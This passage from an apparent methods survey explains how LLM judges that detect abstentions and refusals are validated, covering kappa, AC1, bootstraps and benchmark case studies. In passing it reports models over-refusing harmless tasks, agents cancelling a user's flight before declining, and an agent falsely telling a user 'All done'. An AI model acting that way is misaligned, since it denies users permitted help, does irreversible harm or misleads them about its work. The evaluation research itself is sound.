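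Forced choices alone can't show how many people would accept a label, because different opinions can lead to the same choices. Let *p* be the share of people who choose "abstention" when forced, and let *β* be the probability that someone who chose "not an abstention" would also have accepted "abstention". If people always choose a label they find reasonable, the share who accept "abstention" is *p* + *β*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.3, this share is 30% if *β* = 0 but 51%, a majority, if *β* = 0.3, even though the forced choices are the same.

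Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as the relevance, fluency and factual consistency of a text. They prompted commercial language models repeatedly for both kinds of rating and found that the models resolved such cases very differently. For the fluency of summaries, the models' *β* ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53. For each of several agreement measures, they then picked the best judge and checked how well it decided which outputs to block and how well it estimated how common a property is.

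In the final version, with nine judges, the standard approach selected judges that performed, in the worst case, 31% worse than those selected with response sets. An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, reported a worst case of 34% for five judges rating toxicity. On one task about whether a sentence follows from another, selecting by Cohen's kappa led to the same judge as testing the estimates directly. On fluency, selecting by one forced-choice measure led to GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate. This choice added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

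Guerdan and colleagues partly simulated the human judgements. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so they varied *β* for people over the range they had seen in the models. The results therefore show how badly validation can go wrong if people and judges resolve unclear cases differently, but not how often people and judges differ in this way. None of the 11 tasks concerned abstention, although an abstention rate is the kind of estimate in the second job, and hedged answers are an obvious source of double labels.

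They prefer to define the task so that only one label is right, for instance by adding "maybe" and telling raters when to use it. Where that isn't possible, they recommend response sets. If a study already has forced choices, collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items recovers most of the benefit. Response sets probably take raters more effort, since they have to consider every option.

The three labels in *AbstentionBench* already come close to the first remedy, because annotators can label a hedged answer "partial abstention". Converting the labels to yes or no removes this distinction. Reporting the judge's accuracy separately for full, partial and non-abstentions would have needed no new annotation and would have shown whether the 12% of errors were mostly hedged answers or included plain refusals.

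### Two judges that agree

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studies why models refuse harmless tasks, such as translating an alarming sentence. It checks its automatic judge against a second model rather than against human labels, which are slow to collect. GPT-4o sorted responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and both kinds of refusal counted as refusing. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 270 responses with the same prompt. The two judges agreed 95.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.899.

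The 95.2% measures agreement between two judges, so it can't be compared directly with the 88% for *AbstentionBench*. When the judges give different yes/no labels, exactly one of them is right, but when they give the same label, both may be right or both may be wrong. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 2.4% to 97.6%. Nobody would expect the lower figure from these models, but agreement alone doesn't rule it out.

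The two judges could plausibly share errors. In the reconstructed counts for *AbstentionBench*, GPT-4o missed 14 of the 60 abstentions and Llama 3.3 70B missed 15. If 14 of those were the same responses and the false alarms overlapped too, the two judges would have agreed on 148 of 150 responses, or 98.7%, while each was wrong on more than a tenth of them. Judges from different companies may make similar errors because they were trained on similar text, and here they also received the same instructions. The prompt that Maskey and colleagues used defines an indirect refusal as offering "alternative suggestions without answering the original question". If people would draw that boundary differently, both judges can follow the prompt and still disagree with people.

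The 95.2% also excludes the responses that Claude Sonnet 5 failed to judge for safety reasons. Because the study is about how models handle alarming text, these missing cases may well be among the hardest to classify.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that language-model judges of generated text often gave the same item different scores on different runs, in the worst case almost arbitrarily. A judge that does this can't be accurate on every run, so repeated runs are useful for ruling judges out. But consistent scores don't prove that a judge is accurate, since a phrase list makes the same mistakes every time.

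A second judge is more useful for deciding what people should read. When two judges disagree about a response, at least one of them is wrong, so reading these responses is the quickest way to find unclear instructions. People also need to read some of the responses on which the judges agree, because any errors the judges share will be there. Maskey and colleagues checked a stratified sample by hand and "found the judgments accurate", but they don't report how many responses they read or how many labels they would have changed. Those two numbers would be better evidence of the judge's accuracy than the kappa of 0.899.

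## How is agreement between a metric and people measured?

When people and a detector have labelled the same responses, every common measure of their agreement can be calculated from four counts. The table gives these counts, as reconstructed above, for GPT-4o as a judge in the test half of the *AbstentionBench* sample. Its rows are human labels of responses, whereas the rows of the earlier table for *MARO* were should-abstain labels.

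| | Judge says abstention | Judge says not an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| People say abstention | 46 true positives (TP) | 14 misses (FN) |
| People say not an abstention | 2 false alarms (FP) | 88 true negatives (TN) |

In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) work out how most of these measures relate to one another. *N* is the total number of responses, here 150.

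| Measure | Formula | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / *N* | 0.893 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.958 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.767 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.852 |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − *E*) / (1 − *E*) | 0.770 |
| Phi | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.782 |
| Gwet's AC1 | (accuracy − *G*) / (1 − *G*) | 0.802 |

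F1 leaves out the true negatives, so it depends on which label counts as positive. It is 0.852 for abstentions but 0.917 for non-abstentions.

In the formula for kappa, *E* is the agreement expected by chance if people and the judge kept their own label rates but assigned the labels independently. People labelled 40% of the responses as abstentions, and GPT-4o labelled 32%. By chance, both would say "abstention" on 0.40 × 0.32 = 12.8% of responses and "not an abstention" on 0.60 × 0.68 = 40.8%, so *E* is 53.6%. GPT-4o's actual agreement with people was 35.7 percentage points above *E*, out of a possible 46.4, so kappa is 0.770. AC1 has the same form but uses a different chance term, *G*, and the difference matters most when abstentions are rare.

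### Five names for one number

Papers on judges often also report a correlation. Rao and Callison-Burch show that Pearson's *r*, Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau-b, phi and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal on yes/no labels. Pearson's formula reduces to phi when every value is 0 or 1, and the Matthews coefficient is another name for phi. Spearman's rho is Pearson's *r* computed on ranks. With only two values, all the zeros share one rank and all the ones share another, which changes the scale but not the correlation.

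Kendall's tau-b compares pairs of responses. People and the judge order a pair the same way if it consists of a true positive and a true negative, and in opposite ways if it consists of a miss and a false alarm. GPT-4o's counts give 46 × 88 = 4,048 pairs of the first kind and 14 × 2 = 28 of the second. The difference, 4,020, is the numerator of phi.

Five matching coefficients in a table are therefore one piece of evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch also audited 24 papers on judges. The papers they list as reporting several correlations calculated them from graded or aggregated scores, for which the coefficients do differ. People who score yes/no labels could mistake matching coefficients for separate pieces of evidence, but the audit doesn't show that many have.

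Kappa is not part of this group. It is never further from zero than phi, and the two are equal only when the judge and people apply the label at the same rate. The 8B judge's abstention rate in *AbstentionBench* was close to the human rate, and its kappa and phi are both 0.749. GPT-4o's rate was eight points below the human rate, and its kappa is 0.012 below its phi. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend kappa partly because this gap reflects a mismatch in the rates. But a gap of 0.012 is easy to overlook and doesn't show whether the judge reported too many abstentions or too few, so printing the two rates side by side is clearer.

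### Lenient and strict judges

Accuracy, F1, kappa, phi and AC1 treat misses and false alarms alike, so they don't show whether a judge understates or overstates the abstention rate. GPT-4o understated it by eight points. If its errors had been reversed, with 2 misses and 14 false alarms, people would have found abstentions in 32% of the responses and the judge in 40%. The judge would then have overstated the rate by eight points, but all five scores would have been the same.

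Swapping the errors also changes how many abstentions people found, so this isn't quite a comparison of two judges on the same responses. Even when two judges label the same responses, though, accuracy and kappa can fail to distinguish them. Suppose 50 of 100 responses are abstentions. A strict judge misses 20 of them and raises no false alarms, while a lenient judge misses none and raises 20 false alarms. Both have an accuracy of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.60, but one reports an abstention rate of 30% and the other 70%. Their F1 scores differ (0.75 for the strict judge and 0.83 for the lenient one), but a reader couldn't tell from those two scores which kind of error each judge makes.

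Real judges differ in the direction of their errors. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, the judges Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged compliant responses, while ChatGPT did the reverse. The four counts for each judge show this difference. Rao and Callison-Burch ask researchers to publish those counts, or at least precision and recall, next to any single coefficient.

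### When abstentions are rare

Rao and Callison-Burch give an example in which people find 10 abstentions among 100 responses. A detector finds five of them and raises no false alarms. The table compares this detector with one that never reports an abstention and one that flags five responses at random. The figures for the random detector are calculated from its average counts.

| | Finds half | Never reports one | Flags five at random |
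|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Kappa | 0.643 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.688 | undefined | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.942 | 0.890 | 0.837 |

The useful detector's accuracy is only five points higher than that of the detector that does nothing, but kappa separates the two clearly. The agreement expected by chance is 86% for the useful detector, so it could gain at most 14 points over chance, and it gained nine.

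But kappa also depends on how common abstentions are in the sample, which makes it hard to compare between studies. Consider a judge that always detects 90% of abstentions and correctly clears 95% of other responses:

| Abstentions in the sample | Accuracy | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.925 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.948 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.950 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The judge is equally good in each row, yet its kappa drops from 0.85 to 0.25 while its accuracy rises slightly. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. The low kappa still reflects a real problem. When only 1% of responses are abstentions, most of the responses this judge flags are false alarms, so its "abstention" label is less trustworthy.

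The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as a remedy. Its chance term is *G* = 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average of the two abstention rates. *G* is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pooled labels *differ*, whereas kappa's chance term is roughly the probability that they match. Gwet reasoned that raters guess only on hard cases, and that very lopsided labels suggest there were few of those. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that *G* can never exceed 0.5. For the detector that finds half the abstentions, *G* is 0.139, while kappa's chance term is 0.86.

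As a result, AC1 gives nearly full credit for agreement on the common label, so a detector that never reports an abstention scores 0.890. On Landis and Koch's scale, quoted in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, values from 0.81 count as "almost perfect" agreement. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary, and they chose them for kappa rather than AC1. Applied to AC1, the scale would rate both this detector and the random one "almost perfect".

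Statisticians disagree about how to use AC1, and *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) summarises both sides. Konstantinidis, Le and Gao found in simulations that AC1 often varies less from sample to sample than kappa, and they recommend it for small samples with rare labels. Vach and Gerke object that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the quantity under study. Their objection seems more important for an abstention detector, because a stable estimate is of little use if it barely distinguishes a working detector from one that does nothing. AC1 is better suited to questions where agreement on the common label matters as much as agreement on the rare one.

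### Three or more raters

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to several raters. It averages the agreement over all pairs of raters and uses *p*² + (1 − *p*)² as the chance term, where *p* is the share of all labels that are "abstention". Krippendorff's alpha is almost identical on complete yes/no labels. With *R* raters and *N* responses, it equals Fleiss' kappa plus (1 − kappa) / (*N* × *R*). For a kappa of 0.6 with three raters and 100 responses, the difference is 0.0013, so a study needs only one of the two. Alpha has the advantage of handling missing labels.

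*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which one label is rare. Three experts labelled 200 responses about politically sensitive subjects, mostly image descriptions.

| Label | Pairwise agreement | AC1 | Fleiss' kappa | Share of labels that were "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | 97.3% | 0.97 | 0.73 | 5.2% |
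| Reply in the language of the prompt | 99.0% | 0.99 | 0.24 | 99.3% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the lopsided labels and use AC1 as their main coefficient. But the counts, reconstructed from the percentages, support kappa. The experts assigned 31 refusal labels out of 600 and split on eight responses, so all three must have agreed on a refusal in only five to seven cases. This means at least one expert saw a refusal in 13 to 15 responses, and the experts disagreed about more than half of them. The AC1 of 0.97 mostly reflects the 185 or more responses that no expert labeled a refusal.

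The language label is an even clearer case. The counts imply that the experts split on three responses and that the three experts never all saw a change of language in the same response. Their labels therefore give no evidence that they could agree on what such a change looks like, but a reader couldn't tell this from the AC1 of 0.99.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of judge models, also leaves out kappa because its validation sets are deliberately lopsided. It reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK (a version of kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias). For two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information. When a sample contains only a handful of abstentions, labelling more abstentions, with the weights described earlier, would help much more than switching to a different coefficient.

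### Labels in the middle

All of these formulas assume two labels. Annotators of abstention often have a third, such as "partial abstention". Rao and Callison-Burch analyse a three-label table in which the middle label means something else, namely that the judge or the human annotator *declined to rate* the item. The arithmetic carries over. Here is their table with the labels renamed:

| People | Judge: abstention | Judge: not an abstention | Judge: partial |
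|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Not an abstention | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Partial | 5 | 5 | 10 |

They compare three ways of handling the middle label. The fourth row below adds another, counting partial abstentions as abstentions, which *AbstentionBench* probably did.

| Treatment of "partial" | Responses left | Accuracy | Kappa | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 70 | 0.714 | 0.42 | 57% |
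| Counted as not an abstention | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 45% |
| Kept as a third label | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 45%, plus 20% partial |
| Counted as an abstention | 100 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 65% |

The same 100 pairs of labels give an accuracy from 0.60 to 0.714. The two ways of merging labels give equal accuracy but abstention rates 20 points apart, so readers can't tell from accuracy alone which one a study used.

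The change of meaning matters most for exclusion. When a judge declines to rate a response, the response still has a true label, but nobody recorded it. Leaving the response out may be harmless if such gaps occur at random, but they often don't. In *UDHRBench*, Fanar's safety filter disproportionately blocked judgements of responses that violated human rights. A partial abstention, by contrast, is a recorded label, given by someone who read the response and found that it hedged. Excluding such responses makes the task easier, as excluding the disputed responses did on XSTest.

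Keeping three labels is the most informative option, but it requires deciding how serious each kind of disagreement is. Ordinary kappa treats confusing "partial" with "abstention" as just as serious as confusing opposite labels. A weighted kappa can give half credit when only one of the two labels is "partial". In this table, kappa barely changes with that weighting and stays at 0.37, because half of the 40 disagreements are between opposites. The weights would matter a great deal for a judge whose errors all involved "partial". The five correlation coefficients also differ again with three labels, so a study that reports one has to name it and state what number it assigned to "partial".

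### Three errors in 77

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how the same accuracy can go with very different kappas. They collected responses from 16 models to 200 harmful prompts and studied how the models worded their refusals. Two of the researchers labelled 100 responses, and GPT-5.5, the judge, labelled the same ones.

The main label records whether a response does all, part or none of what the user asked. Li and colleagues kept the middle category, and the judge matched the human labels 95% of the time (kappa 0.857). This is a good result, although the two researchers had agreed with each other on all 100 responses before any discussion. They set a demanding standard because they had refined the definitions together over three rounds of practice.

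People classed 77 of the responses as refusals and marked the features of each. The judge made exactly three errors on each of five features, so its accuracy was 96.1% every time:

| Feature of the refusal | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to help with something else | 96.1% | 0.917 |
| Mentions being an AI | 96.1% | 0.708 |
| States a general moral principle | 96.1% | 0.648 |
| Praises or agrees with the user | 96.1% | 0.646 |
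| Explains before refusing | 96.1% | 0.552 |

Offers of other help were common, so three errors were few compared with the number of correct detections. Praise was rare, and with three errors in 77 responses, a kappa of 0.646 implies that people and the judge agreed on only three cases of it and disagreed on three others. If the judge had missed one of the three they agreed on, kappa would have dropped to 0.47, but accuracy only to 94.8%. A kappa that depends this much on one response can't reliably show small differences between judges.

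Li and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge. People had found two refusals that began with an explanation. Claude missed both and flagged a different one, which gives a kappa of −0.019 despite an accuracy of about 96%.

Another feature was hedging, as in "I don't think I can do this." Neither people nor GPT-5.5 found any hedging in the 77 refusals, so accuracy was 100% and kappa was undefined because its formula divided zero by zero. Claude labelled one refusal as hedged, which changed the kappa between Claude and GPT-5.5 from undefined to 0, although they agreed on 74 of 75 responses. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting the counts in such cases and marking the coefficient as not applicable.

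The perfect score shows that GPT-5.5 raised no false alarms, but the validation set contained no hedged refusals, so it could not test whether GPT-5.5 would detect one. Li and colleagues relied on this untested ability when they reported that none of the 16 models hedged in any of their 2,461 refusals. The human labels make it likely that hedges are rare, since a true rate much above 4% would probably have produced at least one among 77 randomly chosen refusals. Adding a few deliberately written hedged refusals would have tested the judge directly.

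### How precise is a coefficient?

The kappa of 0.643 in the rare-abstention example is based on ten abstentions. The usual large-sample formula gives it a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.93. Researchers often use the bootstrap instead. They draw 100 responses from the 100 they have, putting each one back before drawing the next, compute kappa, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the kappa values form the interval.

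The simple bootstrap treats the responses as independent, but they usually are not. If three systems answer the same question and its wording confuses the judge, the judge may well mislabel all three replies. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend a *cluster bootstrap*, which draws whole questions together with all their responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) draws 5,000 such samples, keeping the four candidate replies to each prompt together. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) includes a proof that such intervals become accurate as the number of items grows.

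Suppose a judge is 88% accurate on 300 responses, three to each of 100 questions. Treating the responses as independent gives a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. If errors on the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the true margin is about 4.7 points. If the judge always gets all three responses to a question right or all three wrong, the margin is 6.4 points, the same as for 100 responses.

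A cluster bootstrap needs a reasonable number of clusters. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had 1,680 responses but only 20 items. For one effect on harmful replies, the standard test gave a *p*-value of 0.025 and the bootstrap gave 0.18, even though the effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the draws. A few draws contained almost no variation in harmful replies, which made the estimated errors unstable. The same problem could occur when validating an abstention detector on hundreds of questions about a handful of documents, especially if abstentions are rare.

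### Agreement on responses and agreement on systems

A pooled coefficient can also hide differences between parts of the data. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a judge with a kappa of 0.9 on a common, easy criterion and 0.2 on a rare, hard one. Pooling all the labels gives a kappa of roughly 0.85 to 0.9, while averaging the two values gives 0.55. Both summaries are legitimate, but a reader needs to know which one a paper reports.

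The same problem arises when researchers use a detector to compare systems. In this invented example, people and two detectors label 200 responses from each of three systems:

| System | Abstention rate by human labels | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 22.5% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 37.5% | 20% |

Detectors X and Y each miss 60 abstentions in total and raise no false alarms. Their pooled two-by-two tables are therefore identical, and every coefficient in this section is the same for both, including an accuracy of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.78. But X misses a quarter of the abstentions from every system, so it still ranks the systems correctly. Y's misses are all in system C, which drops from first place to last in Y's ranking.

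Yang and colleagues found signs of this pattern with a label for responses that promote the Chinese government's narrative. Many of their results rely on the assumption that a judge finds the same share of true cases in every group, so that its misses cancel out when one group's rate is divided by another's. But on the responses that people had also labelled, their main judge, Claude Opus 4.7, missed all 6 cases from non-Chinese models and 17 of 35 from Chinese ones. In the full data, it found the narrative 3.2 times as often in responses from Chinese models as in those from non-Chinese models, while GPT-5.5 found it 1.6 times as often. The human majority labels also gave a ratio of 1.6, on the smaller sample. Six cases are very few, but Yang and colleagues also treat the higher ratio as an upper bound.

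More labels from the same judge don't correct this kind of error. Han and Kim tested how many verdicts a judge needed to identify the system that users preferred, using 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 22 pairs with 25 verdicts each. GPT-6 Luna failed on 16 pairs at every sample size they tried, up to 100, because its preferences were too far from the users'. Comparing rankings is also a coarse test. With nine systems, putting four more pairs in a different order from the human ranking lowers the rank correlation from 0.89 to 0.67.

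A middle label makes it harder to rank systems correctly. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) finds that if a judge behaves the same way towards every system, that consistency is enough to identify the ranking when there are two score levels, but not when there are three or more. Suppose a metric gives one point for a full abstention and half a point for a partial one. System P abstains partially on 60% of questions and never fully, so it should score 0.30. System Q abstains fully on 25% and never partially, so it should score 0.25. A judge that recognises every full abstention but misses half of the partial ones, for both systems, would give P 0.15 and Q 0.25, reversing their order.

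## How closely do judges match people in different scenarios?

Judges match people on almost every response when they only have to label whether a system declined and the response makes that obvious. They do worse on hedged answers, and worse still when they have to decide whether an agent did the right thing.

### Questions about things that don't exist

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked language models about invented people, companies and landmarks, for example which country "Tedoso Hall" is in. The right response is to decline, so any specific answer is a fabrication. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each response a refusal or a hallucination. They checked 200 randomly chosen responses by hand and agreed with the judge's label on all of them.

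Zero errors in 200 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.8%, which is still very good. But the task was easy. The models were told to answer "with a single short phrase", which leaves little room for a long reply that partly declines to answer. The judge was also told to count any specific guess as a hallucination, even a hedged one, which settles the hardest cases in advance.

A simple set of phrase rules did nearly as well, agreeing with Gemini on 96.4% of 24,000 responses. The published precision and recall imply that the rules missed roughly 650 of the responses Gemini labelled as refusals and wrongly flagged about 210 others. On the toxin requests described earlier, where refusals were often indirect, a phrase list agreed with people only 77.5% of the time. Gemini's perfect score is therefore due in large part to the kind of response it had to label.

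Lu and colleagues also validated two harder labels, each on 120 responses about real people and things:

| Label | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, hallucination or refusal | 83.3% | 0.750 |
| Plausibility of a wrong answer, three grades | 85.8% | 0.742 |
| Plausibility of a wrong answer, plausible or not | 86.7% | 0.734 |

A wrong answer counts as plausible if it is the right kind of thing. "France" is a plausible answer to a question about which country a landmark is in, even if the landmark is in Spain, but a person who doesn't exist is not a plausible answer to a question about who someone's father is.

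The last two rows suggest that the number of grades does not explain the lower agreement. Merging the two lower grades raised the number of matching labels only from 103 to 104, and kappa fell slightly. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether an answer was plausible at all, which depends on world knowledge and on how strictly the annotator interprets "plausible".

The samples also differed. The 200 refusal labels came from a random sample, while the sample for the first row deliberately covered subjects with ambiguous or changing answers, such as a person's occupation. That choice may explain some of the gap between 100% and 83%.

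### Answers based on a search

Responses are messier when a model can search for information. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with and without a search tool. On average, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the abstention rate on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response abstained. To validate these judgements, one person labelled 100 of GPT-4o-mini's own responses to unanswerable questions, and the judge agreed with 84 of the labels. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, only the judge labelled the response an abstention.

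Xie and colleagues call this lean acceptable because it "does not systematically favor any particular model". Their validation can't support that claim because all 100 responses came from one model. That model was also the judge, and its error rate on its own responses may differ from its error rate on responses written by Llama or Mistral.

With search, eight of the nine models had abstention rates between 47.6% and 53.2%. In the validation sample, the judge reported four more abstentions than the annotator did, a net error of four percentage points. If the judge's net error were four points for some models and zero for others, most of the ranking could change.

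The 10 to 6 split doesn't establish which direction of error is more common. If both were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. With only one annotator, that person's mistakes also count as errors by the judge.

The comparison between searching and not searching also needs its own check. Xie and colleagues adapted the *AbstentionBench* prompt and added a rule for search, under which a response that expresses uncertainty but carries on searching or answering is not an abstention. The judge may therefore be less likely to count the same hedge as an abstention when the response mentions a search. That would lower the measured abstention rate with search even if the models hedged just as often. Having people label responses from several models, half of them written with search, would test both this possibility and the claim about favouritism.

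Two other judges, both versions of Llama 4, labelled GPT-4o-mini's responses. On average, pairs of the three judges agreed on 92.3% of the abstention labels, compared with 84% for GPT-4o-mini and the annotator. This may be because the judges share errors, as discussed earlier for judges with the same instructions, or because the annotator was sometimes wrong.

In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave notes from earlier tasks to agents that searched Wikipedia. They measured the share of unanswerable questions that received an "acceptable" response, which is slightly broader than abstention because it includes requests for clarification as well as refusals. GPT-5.4 mini judged the responses, and they report that it agreed highly with people on randomly sampled cases. They scored answerable questions by exact matching,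 without the judge, so a judge that detected too many abstentions could only make the systems look better.

Some of their effects are far too large to come from judging errors. Fixed written advice raised the acceptable share for DeepSeek-V3.2 on one dataset from 19.5% to 60.7%. But one of the memory methods raised it only to 24.3%. That 4.8-point gain is about the size of the judge's net error in the search study, so it is convincing only if the judge errs equally often with and without the notes.

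### Impossible programming requests

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked 17 models for code that could not exist. Some requests named a software package that nobody had published, and others asked for an algorithm that mathematicians have proved impossible. Claude Opus 4.6 judged each response using a short memo that explained why the request could not be met. The table compares its labels with human labels on 138 responses.

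| People | Judge: hallucination | Judge: refusal | Judge: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| Correct | 5 | 0 | 47 |

"Correct" here means a sound answer without a refusal, such as one that fixes a misspelled package name and uses the real package. The judge matched people on 130 of the 138 responses (94%), with a kappa of 0.91. That kappa is much higher than the 0.750 for the three-way label on factual questions, so a third label doesn't always mean weak agreement. The memo and six written decision rules probably helped. Under one of the rules, a response that calls the task impossible and then writes the code anyway is a hallucination.

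With all responses other than refusals grouped together, the judge classified 135 of 138 responses correctly (kappa 0.95). It found every refusal, and its three errors were all non-refusals that it labelled as refusals.

The memo may have contributed to those errors. Dasu and colleagues noticed that the judge often returned "refusal" when given an empty answer and a memo saying the task was impossible. An empty answer contains no refusal, so the judge must have taken its label from the memo. Information about the right behaviour might have influenced the response labels in *AbstentionBench* too. Dasu and colleagues added a fixed rule for responses that had used up their whole length limit on reasoning. The rule applied to 33 of the study's 6,137 responses.

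The results on solvable requests are consistent with this. The models received 91 requests that closely resembled the impossible ones but could be met, and the judge reported only one refusal in 1,547 responses. In the validation sample, it labelled 3 of the 45 hallucinations as refusals. The false alarms may therefore be concentrated on impossible requests, where the memo suggests that a refusal is the right response. Responses to solvable requests may also have rarely contained anything that looked like a refusal.

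### Agents that act first and decline afterwards

An agent is a language model that uses software tools to act, for example to book travel or delete files. Whether it abstained depends on both what it did and what it told the user, and the two can differ.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user wants to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. A careful agent would look for the seat before cancelling. The models instead cancelled the flight, found no suitable replacement and told the user the rebooking had failed, leaving the user with no flight.

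Suppose the agent's final message is "There's no window seat on the next departure, so I haven't rebooked you. Would an aisle seat do?" A judge that reads only this message would probably count it as a request for clarification, which is a form of abstention. Under the judge's instructions, a warning after the action doesn't count, but the judge can't tell from this message that the cancellation has already gone through.

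A program that checks only the tool calls would catch the cancellation, but it would approve an agent that looked up a few flights, stopped and wrote "All done". That agent would have done no damage, but the user would wrongly believe the new booking was in place.

Liu and colleagues therefore combine both checks. Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. One task in each pair is sound, and the other contains a single problem that should make the agent stop, such as a missing detail or a tool that always fails. For tasks that change something, the call check compares the log with a list of critical tools, such as the one that cancels a booking. To pass a should-abstain task, the agent must call none of these tools, and the judge, GPT-5.4, must label the final message an abstention.

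The table shows how 17 models' runs on the should-abstain tasks divided.

| | Message declines | Message doesn't decline |
|---|---|---|
| No critical tool called | 59.9% (successful abstention) | 17.8% (silent) |
| Critical tool called | 2.6% (declined too late) | 19.7% (no abstention) |

Checking only the calls would have counted the silent runs as successes, and using only a judge would have counted the late ones. The late runs are a small share of the total but are unevenly distributed. On tasks that change something, the judge labelled 63.0% of the final messages as abstentions, while the combined check passed 58.5% of the runs. GPT-5.1 declined too late in 10.1% of these runs, so a judge alone would have overstated its success rate by about ten points, roughly twice as much as for the average model.

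About half of the tasks ask only for information, such as a summary of a customer's records. These tasks usually have no critical tools to check, so the judge alone decides whether a run passes. For this reason, 17 of the 115 late runs passed.

The call check has its own weakness, because it compares only the names of tools and not what the agent did with them. In one published example, the sound task asks the agent to copy a file into an archive, and the should-abstain version also asks it to permanently delete everything in the user's documents folder. Liu and colleagues say the agent should refuse the deletion and complete the safe steps, but they build the list of critical tools for a should-abstain task partly from the actions in its sound version, which here include copying the file. An agent that copied the file and refused the deletion would therefore fail the call check, even though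 it did what they recommend.

### Testing the judge of the final message

Liu and colleagues revised the judge's instructions over three main rounds. In each round, two of the researchers reviewed the judge's labels on a sample of 100 task pairs and changed the instructions where needed. Under the early versions, for example, the judge failed to recognise partial abstention, in which an agent completes the safe steps and blocks the dangerous one.

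They then ran two validation rounds on responses from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash. In each round, three annotators labelled every response, and their majority vote served as the reference.

| | Researchers | Outside annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 200 | 80 |
| All three annotators agreed | 91.5% | 93.8% |
| Fleiss' kappa between annotators | 0.865 | 0.913 |
| Judge's false alarms | 4 | 1 |
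| Abstentions the judge missed | 0 | 1 |

The outside round is the better evidence because its annotators had not written the definition of abstention and its 40 task pairs were not among the 100 in the researchers' round. Those 100 may well have overlapped with the samples that guided the revisions, since the benchmark has only 263 pairs. Agreement in the outside round was still 97.5%, so any advantage from tuning seems small.

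As in *AbstentionBench*, the judge's prompt gives the expected behaviour, and it also names the scenario. When Liu and colleagues tested 200 items, naming the scenario changed about 1.5% of the labels. That is only three labels, but the judge made only four errors in the researchers' round. The expected behaviour is the stronger hint because it points directly at one of the two answers, so the reversal test suggested for *AbstentionBench* would be useful here too.

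The human labels validate only the judge's reading of the message. The 98% agreement in the researchers' round therefore doesn't show how often people would agree with the combined result on whether an agent passed or failed a task. In the file-copying example, people might well pass an agent that fails the call check.

Liu and colleagues also gave two other judges the same prompt. The number of errors in this table follows from the published percentages.

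| Judge | Agreement with people on 277 responses | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.1% | 8 |
| Majority vote of all three | 94.6% | 15 |
| GLM-5 | 94.2% | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.7% | 34 |

The majority vote did worse than GPT-5.4 alone because the two weaker judges could outvote it. Part of GPT-5.4's lead may come from the revisions, if the researchers were correcting its mistakes in particular. (Eight errors is also two more than the validation rounds found on almost the same responses. GPT-5.4 doesn't let users set its temperature to zero, so a second run may have changed a few labels.)

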